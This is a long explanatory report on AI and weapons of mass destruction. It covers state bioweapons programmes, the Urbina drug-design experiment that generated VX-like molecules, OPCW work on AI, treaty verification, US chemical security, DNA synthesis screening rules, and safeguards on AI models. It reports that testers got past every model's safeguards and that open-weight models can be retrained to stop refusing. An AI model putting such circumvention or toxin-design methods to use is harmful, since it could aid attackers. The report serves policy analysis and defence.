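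In 2005, the State Department named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria. The 2025 list has no entry for either under the convention. In 2012, the department called Russia's compliance "unclear", which the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticised as too lenient. Since 2021, it has said that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Outsiders cannot tell how much of these changes is due to better intelligence and how much to politics. An official told reporters in 2005 that checking compliance was a "real challenge", according to the Arms Control Association, and the convention still has no inspectors.

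Some newer evidence comes from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the five biological cases that Portside described. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic was more careful and did not name the users, and WDBO reports only that their research could have led to weapons. One request was about making a virus more harmful, which some scientists also do for defensive reasons.

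The same Anthropic report has clearer evidence that military researchers use commercial chatbots. A user in China with apparent links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to help write software for choosing air-defence targets. A group in Yemen used it to work on guided rockets. None of these people worked on biology, but their cases make it hard to argue that a state weapons programme would be too proud or cautious to use an American company's AI. Anthropic also thinks that a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model, although the company saw no sign that states were prioritising this.

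### Would a state want a weapon that could spread to its own people?

A state's offensive programme could work on anthrax or toxins rather than a contagious disease, and most ordinary military reasons for wanting a biological weapon favour non-contagious agents. A general wants to know whom a weapon will harm and when. A contagious disease might take weeks to affect an enemy and then infect the army that released it. Ord suggested deterrence as a motive, but Thorstad objected that nuclear weapons are better targeted.

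A government also can't deter other countries with a pandemic weapon they don't know about. If it announced the weapon, it would be admitting to a breach of the convention and giving every other country a reason to act against it.

The argument is strong, but it assumes a government that is sensible, informed and in control of its scientists. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon even though the disease could have spread to Soviet citizens. A government might hope to protect its people with a vaccine, or believe that distance would protect them. Leaders who expected to lose power and perhaps be killed might also care less about what came afterwards.

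AI could affect this calculation in either direction. If it made a weapon's effects more predictable, a state might find the weapon more attractive, as Sandbrink thought, or might see more clearly that the disease would spread back across its own border. Reviewers often found Mythos 5's answers too optimistic, so an official who believed a model's confident forecast could make a terrible mistake.

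A state could also cause a pandemic by accident while studying an agent it never intends to use. In 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. The accident could have been far worse if the agent had been contagious.

### Known programmes and rare disasters

Security officials usually begin with this list of countries and ask what each is likely to do next. In their 2026 assessment, quoted in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, they say that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and that several states probably have active offensive programmes. But an analyst who thinks a government has no reason to start a pandemic will rate the risk as remote and spend more time on that government's missiles.

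Effective altruists add up remote possibilities across programmes and years. Suppose, hypothetically, that five programmes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting a contagious agent escape. An official assessing one programme for the coming year could easily set aside a risk of 0.1%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one escape from the five would be about 22%. Few escapes would become pandemics, let alone threaten humanity's survival. Still, two people could agree about the risk from each programme and disagree about whether the subject deserves much attention.

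Effective altruists and national security agencies may also want different remedies. The Belfer Center argues that the United States must keep its lead over rivals in AI and biotechnology, because the same tools can reduce the expertise, time and cost of designing a biological weapon. That makes sense if the danger is a particular rival, but a race could increase the danger from accidents or a rare fanatic by giving more laboratories a reason to explore dangerous designs. To limit those dangers, it would be better never to build some things. Nearly all the scientists in the field have agreed not to make mirror bacteria, for example. A secret state programme would not have to join such an agreement, and other countries might not find out that it hadn't.

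## Chemical weapons and the two weapons treaties

A country that suspects another of making chemical weapons can ask an international body to send inspectors, but no such body exists for biological weapons. Security agencies worry about both kinds of weapon, while people who study existential risk write mostly about biological ones.

### Why existential-risk researchers pay them little attention

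Attackers have used chemical weapons often and recently. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden et al., 2022) mentions their use in the Syrian civil war and in several assassinations and attempted assassinations. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. In 2017, attackers in a Malaysian airport used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin after failing to do so with anthrax. An official guessing whether the next attack will be chemical or biological has good reason to say chemical.

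But the victims of a nerve agent do not infect anyone, so an attacker who wants to kill more people needs more of the agent. Armies in the First World War released about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents and killed roughly 90,000 people, or one person for every 1.4 tonnes. Modern nerve agents are much deadlier, but even if an attacker needed only a thousandth as much per death, killing eight billion people would take about 11 million tonnes, around 150 times the total that countries have declared to the OPCW.

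That nearly settles the matter for someone mainly worried about extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used past chemical attacks mostly to estimate how severe a biological attack could be. An exception is the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group concerned with AI and existential risks, which has published a statement on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The Urbina experiment

The best-known evidence on AI and chemical weapons comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug discovery company in North Carolina. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a conference every two years on how new science might affect the weapons treaties. In 2020, the company received an invitation to speak there about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Its scientists admitted that the idea "had never previously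 struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, who work at the company, tried it. Their software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules, scores each one and uses the scores to guide its search. It is normally used to design medicines, so it penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic. The scientists rewarded toxicity instead and asked for molecules similar to VX, without giving the software VX's exact structure.

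Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. The appearance of VX suggests that the predictions had some basis. Urbina said the work felt no different from the company's ordinary drug searches.

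He and Ekins were uneasy enough to stop there. They did not narrow the list, and nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. With Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, they published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and also briefed the White House science office.

The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment did not show that the new molecules were toxic. If 1% of the 40,000 were as deadly as predicted, there would be 400 new poisons, but nobody would know which 400. A laboratory that made and tested one candidate a day would need about 110 years to get through the list.

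Someone would then have to work out how to make the chosen molecule, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it without being poisoned, and find a way to deliver it. Software that ranks molecules by predicted toxicity does none of these things. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that regulating such software could be premature without evidence that it would readily lead to a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

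Most attackers would also have little use for a new nerve agent. Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, note that chemists already know how to make the traditional ones, which would be easier than developing a new one. VX is already deadly enough for a terrorist attack. A new agent would appeal more to a state that hoped to avoid detection, although the Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban it.

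The four authors recommended controlled access to such models, better ethics training for science students, and a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be designing poisons. They also worried about companies that make molecules to order, which they said faced few if any checks on new, extremely toxic compounds.

### What is known about chatbots and chemical weapons

Researchers know less about chemical uplift from LLMs than about biological uplift. No published trial seems to have put beginners in a chemistry laboratory for weeks, as Active Site did for biology. Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material advantage from AI in planning chemical attacks, which is mildly reassuring, but a written plan is a poor guide to what someone could make.

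Developers often use multiple-choice tests to measure a model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon tested one of its models with 408 questions from WMDP-Chem, a public test of this kind. Amazon also tested how the model responded to pictures of chemicals, and ran separate studies with people. Amazon says a model crosses its danger threshold if it gives a non-expert enough help to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon.

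The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar quiz for chemistry, whereas the model's biological assessment also included a trial with human participants. Its chemistry section acknowledges that a high score does not demonstrate an ability to make or use a weapon. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also had very little expert feedback on chemical weapons.

A determined amateur may need less help with chemistry than with biology. Brent and McKelvey's main example of a self-taught attacker, Anders Breivik, succeeded at chemistry. He never had to keep a living culture growing, but a chemical attacker wouldn't have to either. However, LLMs sometimes describe chemical reactions that do not exist or give false safety instructions, according to the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025). A beginner who believed them could be injured well before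 harming anyone else.

According to the same review, even a small reduction in difficulty could multiply what malicious people can do. How much this matters depends on how common attacks already are. If, for illustration, a deadly chemical attack happened once every ten years and a deadly biological one once every fifty, and AI doubled both rates, there would be five more chemical attacks and one more biological attack every fifty years. A counter-terrorism agency could therefore reasonably want better chemical tests than it has, even though the 2024 Homeland Security report warned about both kinds of weapon.

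### How the OPCW has taken up AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the head of the OPCW to have a Scientific Advisory Board. The board discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017. In 2018 and 2023, it recommended that the organisation follow the use of AI in chemistry. In October 2024, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on the subject for 190 participants from 46 member states. The OPCW then set up a temporary working group of 15 experts, which ran throughout 2025.

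The group published its findings in March 2026 as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that AI tools can now suggest how to make a given molecule, which used to take a chemist's experience, and that some vendors offer these tools with little or no check on who the user is. It said the tools could make the work easier to plan. Historically, would-be weapon makers have also needed ingredients, equipment, and practice at fixing and scaling up reactions.

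The group was more concerned about people combining such software with cloud laboratories, and it cited a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations running them. Investigators who look for suspicious chemical purchases could miss a remote customer, who might never buy or handle any chemicals. But the laboratory's operator would see the order, so a remote service that checks its customers could be easier to police than a private workshop.

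The group based these findings mainly on published research and 26 presentations, ten of them by its own members. Its findings on misuse relied heavily on the Urbina experiment and reviews of what automation might do. The group did not measure uplift or estimate how likely an AI-assisted chemical attack is.

It made 16 recommendations, and eight of them concern the OPCW's own use of AI. They include:

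- software to translate and organise the declarations that countries submit, with a human expert approving each record;
- AI models that help identify chemicals from laboratory and sensor data;
- simulated chemical plants for training inspectors;
- a secure chatbot, disconnected from outside networks, for staff;
- hiring data scientists and software engineers.

To address misuse more directly, the group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and warn them about the risks. It also wants a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI, so it would have to persuade companies to cooperate.

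Its boldest proposal is that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals that resemble known weapons and find gaps in its control lists before anyone else does. This would in effect repeat and extend the Urbina experiment for defence. It seems worthwhile, since inspectors cannot look for chemicals they have never thought of, but the results would be an attractive target for theft.

The OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge with British support and chose four projects. The working group thought the results might help detect chemicals. In a 2026 submission to the United Nations, the OPCW reported more training on AI and its first joint training with the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

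### One treaty with inspectors and one without

That unit has a few staff and no power to conduct inspections. The two treaties ban similar conduct but differ greatly in their provisions for checking compliance.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members in 2022 | 193 | 184 |
| What members report | Compulsory declarations of weapons and relevant chemical plants | Annual reports that many members do not submit |
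| Who checks | OPCW inspectors | No international body |
| Who reviews new science | The Scientific Advisory Board | No standing process as of 2022 |

By 2022, chemical weapons inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 99% of the stockpiles that countries had declared, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. But inspectors are much better at confirming what a government declares than at finding what it hides. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the Novichok attack in Salisbury, for which Britain blames Russia.

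A ban on biological weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, even with inspectors. A chemical arsenal meant for war usually involves tonnes of material and a factory, whereas a biological programme can keep a small sample and grow more later, using equipment that vaccine makers also own. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological treaty in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial and defence secrets.

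### Trump's proposal for AI verification

President Trump surprised arms-control specialists on 23 September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would do this by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed reckless experiments for COVID-19.

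He did not explain how the system would work. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the specialist disarmament site The Trench, complains that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and that the passage "contained little substance".

Judging by the OPCW group's recommendations, AI could translate reports, compare them with earlier ones and point out inconsistencies. It could also search satellite images, scientific papers and trade records for signs of a facility that a government had not reported. But the biological treaty has only patchy annual reports for such a system to analyse, whereas the OPCW has decades of compulsory declarations.

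It also cannot reveal what happens inside a building or whether research on a dangerous virus is meant for a vaccine or a weapon. Software might learn to recognise suspicious patterns, but it would have few confirmed secret programmes to learn from, and the next one may look different.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose five of 10,000 laboratories hide weapons work. An AI system that flagged 90% of the guilty laboratories and only 2% of the innocent ones would flag four or five guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 45 would be correct. The system would still be very useful to inspectors, who could visit some 200 places instead of 10,000, but without inspectors nobody could settle the roughly 200 false accusations.

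It is also hard to see how everyone could trust the system. Russia or China would probably not accept the results of an American model that they could not examine. If they could, a government that was cheating might learn how to evade detection. An international body could run the model and have human experts review its output, much as the OPCW group proposes for declarations, but members would first have to agree to create that body.

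Trump said he would meet international leaders about the project, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the attention from a head of state. It has long supported using new technology to strengthen the treaty, and pointed to its own work on making biological research more transparent. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2025, Fluegel urged the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more on using the political opportunity.

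Fluegel's advice is sensible even if the AI system never works. American opposition had blocked verification for more than two decades, so a change in the American position could matter more than any software. The proposal will be more credible if the United States says whether it would accept inspections of its own laboratories and companies.

### The lapse of the American chemical-security programme

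An attacker who steals a dangerous chemical, or releases it where it is stored, doesn't have to make it and has little need of AI. For 16 years, the United States used the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme to prevent such thefts and releases. *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what happened when the programme ended.

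The Department of Homeland Security started the programme in 2007. By 2023, it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. Owners had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals.

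Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023).

Site owners now decide how much security they need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, still offers voluntary help but has cut most of its on-site assessments. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. CISA had not formally assessed the effect of ending the programme, so the evidence that sites are less safe comes mostly from officials and from interviews with industry groups and six companies.

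The people interviewed agreed that the biggest loss was the vetting of workers and visitors, because only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist. CISA was checking about 500,000 people when the programme ended, and over the years it found 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each person found. Thirteen is a small number, and being on a watchlist does not prove that someone is planning an attack. But the annual cost was only a twentieth of the budget of the American centre that tests AI models.

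GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS rejected the recommendation, and GAO acknowledges that a voluntary scheme without regulations could raise difficult legal and practical questions. The trade publisher 3E reports that Representative Laurel Lee of Florida proposed reviving the programme through an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of GAO's report in September 2026, owners still had no federal programme for checking their workers for terrorist ties.

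## Which safeguards could stop an attack?

Checking chemical workers against a terrorist watchlist can stop an attacker whether or not they have used AI. Many of the safeguards now proposed against AI-assisted biological attacks can do the same, because they control something every attacker needs. Others apply to the AI model itself. In August 2026, Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND recommended nine measures, including some of each kind, because they thought no single safeguard would be enough.

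### RAND's nine measures

RAND (2026) says that cutting off access to information and materials may stop a lone individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so it may be easier to deter them by making an attack more expensive or more likely to be discovered. The table applies this reasoning to all nine measures.

| Measures | Against a lone novice | Against a well-funded group or state |
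|---|---|---|
| Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, including open models | Strong, if the novice depends on the AI | Weak, because it may have its own experts and models |
| One expands checks on biological materials and the people who buy them | Strong, because a novice has few other sources | Moderate, because it may make its own |
| Two detect misuse, by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs | Fairly strong, because novices make mistakes | Moderate, because it hides better but has more to hide |
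| Three deter attacks, through early warning, tracing the attacker and rapid response | Uncertain, because some attackers do not care what happens to them | Stronger, because it has more to lose |

Imperfect safeguards can add up to a good defence. Suppose an attacker has to get past four safeguards, and each independently stops 60% of novices. About 2.6% of novices (0.4⁴) would get past all four. If each safeguard stops only 10% of well-funded groups, about 66% would get through. The 2.6% estimate is probably too low, since a novice resourceful enough to beat one safeguard is more likely to beat the next.

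RAND expects some of the measures to take years to build, and thinks several will not work well if the United States acts alone.

### Safeguards on AI models

The most basic safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can also add classifiers, separate AI models that read the questions and answers and block any that look dangerous. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends the same kind of filter for biological design tools, along with rewards for people who report flaws in a model's safeguards.

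A filter that blocks every question about viruses would also block vaccine researchers. Companies can partly avoid this through vetted access, offering stronger biological help only to people whose identity and work they have checked. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes an example from August, when Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Anthropic did not offer protein design and other research biology for general use in its most capable model.

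Companies also monitor accounts, because a series of questions can be worrying even if each one looks ordinary. Anthropic's September 2026 report of biological research it had blocked is the best public evidence that this can work. According to CBS News, the people Anthropic stopped were scientists, so monitoring can sometimes catch trained users. But Anthropic could report only the cases it noticed, and nobody outside the company can tell what share of the total those were. A banned user can also try another company, so companies have good reason to share warnings.

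Safeguards make misuse harder but don't rule it out. By December 2025, AISI's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every model they had tested. The added difficulty still helps against novices, who may give up or reveal themselves while trying.

### Why open-weight models limit these safeguards

Most of these protections work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no account to monitor or close. They can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If the model later proves dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies.

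The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, accepts that how well a safeguard works may depend on how the developer releases the model. For an open-weight model, the developer has to put most safeguards in place before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, although AISI found that further training might undo this in a protein model. It can also decide not to release the model.

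Safeguards on closed models may therefore only delay access to a dangerous ability until open models catch up. A year's delay, for example, is valuable if governments use it to strengthen other defences, but much less so if they treat the problem as solved.

Guerra also worries about open biological tools and data. She told Owens that drug companies already restrict access to much of what they produce, while universities and research institutes often publish theirs. She supports building large new collections of biological data, but wants to restrict the most easily misused parts to legitimate scientists. One objection is that restrictions slow down research, and open data has helped biology a great deal. Her proposal is easier to defend if the restricted part stays small.

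### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Some dangerous information comes from scientists themselves, as Kevin Esvelt has long complained. In July 2026, the White House stopped federal funding for certain high-risk research in the life sciences and expanded independent review of potentially dangerous studies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also sets up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology, including research done entirely on computers. The policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

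The policy could reduce laboratory accidents and the supply of dangerous findings, so it would be useful even if terrorists never used chatbots. But it works by withholding federal money, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The federal government's new rules on synthetic DNA have a similar gap.

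### How companies check a DNA order

In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian invented a company and had a short piece of smallpox DNA sent to a house in London. He had taken scientific advice on keeping it harmless. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says many suppliers at the time checked their orders only sometimes or not at all. Several large companies agreed on a common procedure for checking orders in 2009.

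Gammack, who runs the DNA synthesis company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how synthetic DNA orders are screened now in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company's software first compares the order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, their institution and their plans for the DNA, then decides whether to make it.

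US guidance from 2023 recommends that suppliers check every customer's identity. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could contribute to disease or toxicity, the supplier should also confirm that the customer has a legitimate use for it. A virologist at a university can usually show this easily. Gammack says that borderline cases depend on subjective judgement, and he wants standards that an auditor could check.

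Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so screening software raises false alarms that a specialist has to examine. As DNA has become cheaper, the specialist's time has become a larger part of the cost. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they dropped the idea within months, after criticism. Gammack says a company that skips screening today may win orders from one that doesn't.

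### Matching known sequences and judging function

Screening for known sequences works well if an attacker wants a known pathogen, as most novices probably would, but less well against a new design. Two proteins can do the same thing even if their sequences are quite different, and AI tools are good at proposing such variants.

In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned by AI could pass the screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies had distributed fixes before the paper appeared. This good outcome depended on well-meaning researchers finding the problem first.

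A better system would screen sequences by what they do, whatever they look like, but this is very hard. In 2010, the National Academies concluded that nobody could predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Prediction has improved since, especially for single proteins, but the 2023 guidance still said that a full database of harmful sequences might not exist. Such a database would also be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, deals with this by encrypting both the database and the customer's order before comparing them.

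CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will be inadequate once new organisms are fairly easy to design, but says this is considerably beyond today's AI. For now, fixed lists still cover the attackers about whom there is most evidence. Researchers who tested the wider system found that a determined customer can still get past it, so it needs more than better software.

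### Which American rules are binding

The Biden administration published a screening framework in April 2024. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed it. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to compare sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with official lists of dangerous agents. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and also check for harmful sequences from organisms not on those lists.

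On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also wanted screening to cover research without federal funding. The officials missed the deadline by 15 months.

Lawyers and researchers disagreed about whether the October 2026 standard would still take effect. Ram (2026), writing in the legal publication Law360 on 2 October, treated it as imminent and complained that the government had not issued the promised guidance. Epstein and colleagues thought the May 2025 order had cancelled the requirements. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's ASPR said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. A supplier could reasonably have doubted that anyone would enforce the standard.

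The uncertainty ended after 23 days, on 5 November 2026, when the White House replaced the framework with a national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy in detail. It takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. People and institutions with federal life sciences funding will have to use only certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

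To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the federal standards agency, NIST, has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers and their software, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' own claims.

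Most of the buyers bound by the policy are university scientists, who are much less likely to carry out an attack than an unknown buyer without a grant. The policy affects buyers without grants only through the suppliers. NTI says a company that sells to both grant-funded and private customers may choose to screen them all but does not have to, and a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to take part.

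American biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified approval, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt hoped suppliers would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines.

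### The bills in Congress and California, and rules abroad

Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every gene synthesis supplier to screen orders. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would do this. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would write the rules and NIST would run a place to test new biosecurity tools. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would cover all providers that sell to American customers and would include audits and tests in which experts try to evade the screening.

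Neither S. 3741 nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by 12 November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the main proposals elsewhere. In the European Union, a bill from December 2025 would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA there, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. By January 2026, the government had said it would consider compulsory screening, according to the campaign group ARI (2026).

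| Rule | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of 5 November 2026 | Holders of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Binding in stages, fully from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Providers that sell to American customers | Not law as of 12 November 2026 |
| California's AB 1864 | Providers, within the state | Introduced in February 2026, and still a bill when Gammack wrote, after June |
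| UK guidance of October 2024 | Providers and users in Britain | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |

Most of the world's suppliers face no such rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because some companies may screen without advertising it and many of the largest do screen, including BGI in China.

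American law could also affect companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so those companies would have a strong reason to follow it. They think a law covering the whole US market might reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants over 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of companies would stop it. An attacker refused by one supplier might then try another, so it matters that the November policy has suspicious orders reported to the authorities.

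### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials urged Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The trade magazine GEN published the text as *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of the major AI companies and some of AI's critics supported it, according to a summary on HEAL Security. Leodex's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Congress to regulate synthetic DNA sales* lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the signatories.

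The AI executives' support for the law could be self-interested, because DNA companies would bear most of the cost of screening and the law would not regulate open-weight models. But Gammack also signed the request to Congress, and his company would have to follow the rules. He has a commercial reason to support compulsory screening too, since it would stop less careful competitors from undercutting him. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so legislators should make sure that the rules do not keep new companies out of the market.

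The letter shows that people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can agree on this measure, probably because it places little burden on legitimate scientists and is worth having under most views of the risk. The letter provides little evidence about how likely an attack is.

### Warning signs and deterrence

A chatbot company might see a strange series of questions, and a DNA synthesis company might refuse an order. Each may have too little evidence to justify calling the police. RAND wants companies and governments to combine such information, because signs that look harmless separately can be alarming together.

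Sharing information about suspicious buyers is probably the best chance of catching a capable group before an attack, but it requires companies to give up some of their customers' privacy. A biotech company's DNA orders can reveal what it is developing. Epstein and colleagues say suppliers have long found it difficult to report customers to law enforcement, partly because they need those customers' trust. Cooperation between countries is harder still, and Mehta and Hopkins think mistrust between the United States and China can prevent such sharing.

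Deterrence works only if the attacker expects to be identified or to fail. Identification is slow. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters died seven years after the attack without facing trial. In a 2026 article summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that methods for tracing an attacker have improved since then, but that attackers might use AI to design agents these methods can't trace.

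Good preparation can also deter attackers, because an attack that doctors quickly contain achieves less. It might well deter a state that wants a military advantage, but perhaps not someone who mainly wants attention. The anthrax letters infected only 22 people, but 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times.

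### Masks, clean air and early detection

Every safeguard discussed so far, except rapid response, is meant to prevent an attack. Many effective altruists favour respirators, cleaner indoor air and early detection, which work against any contagious outbreak, whatever its cause.

Defences that reduce the damage from every pandemic, whatever its cause, are a good choice for people who cannot agree about AI. Suppose deliberate attacks account for a tenth of the harm humanity should expect from pandemics. Safeguards that prevent half of those attacks would reduce the total harm by 5%, while defences that halve the damage from every pandemic would reduce it by 50%. If attacks account for nine-tenths of the harm, the figures are 45% and 50%. A sceptic and an effective altruist could therefore both support the defences, although a full comparison would also have to include what each option costs.

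Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow quickly. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner is a sixteenth of the size. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its AI model can recognise both natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Officials lose the benefit of early detection if they wait several weeks to act.

Masks and clean air reduce the number of people each patient infects. If that number is normally two, completely protecting 60% of risky encounters lowers it to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. If it is normally six, the same protection lowers it only to 2.4, and the outbreak keeps growing. Shrinking that outbreak would require protecting more than five in six risky encounters. With a very contagious disease, the number of people who wear a good mask may therefore matter more than whether the mask filters 99% or 99.9% of particles.

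Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, calls it only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI shortens the time needed to develop dangerous capabilities, so it is risky to wait for an outbreak before building defences.

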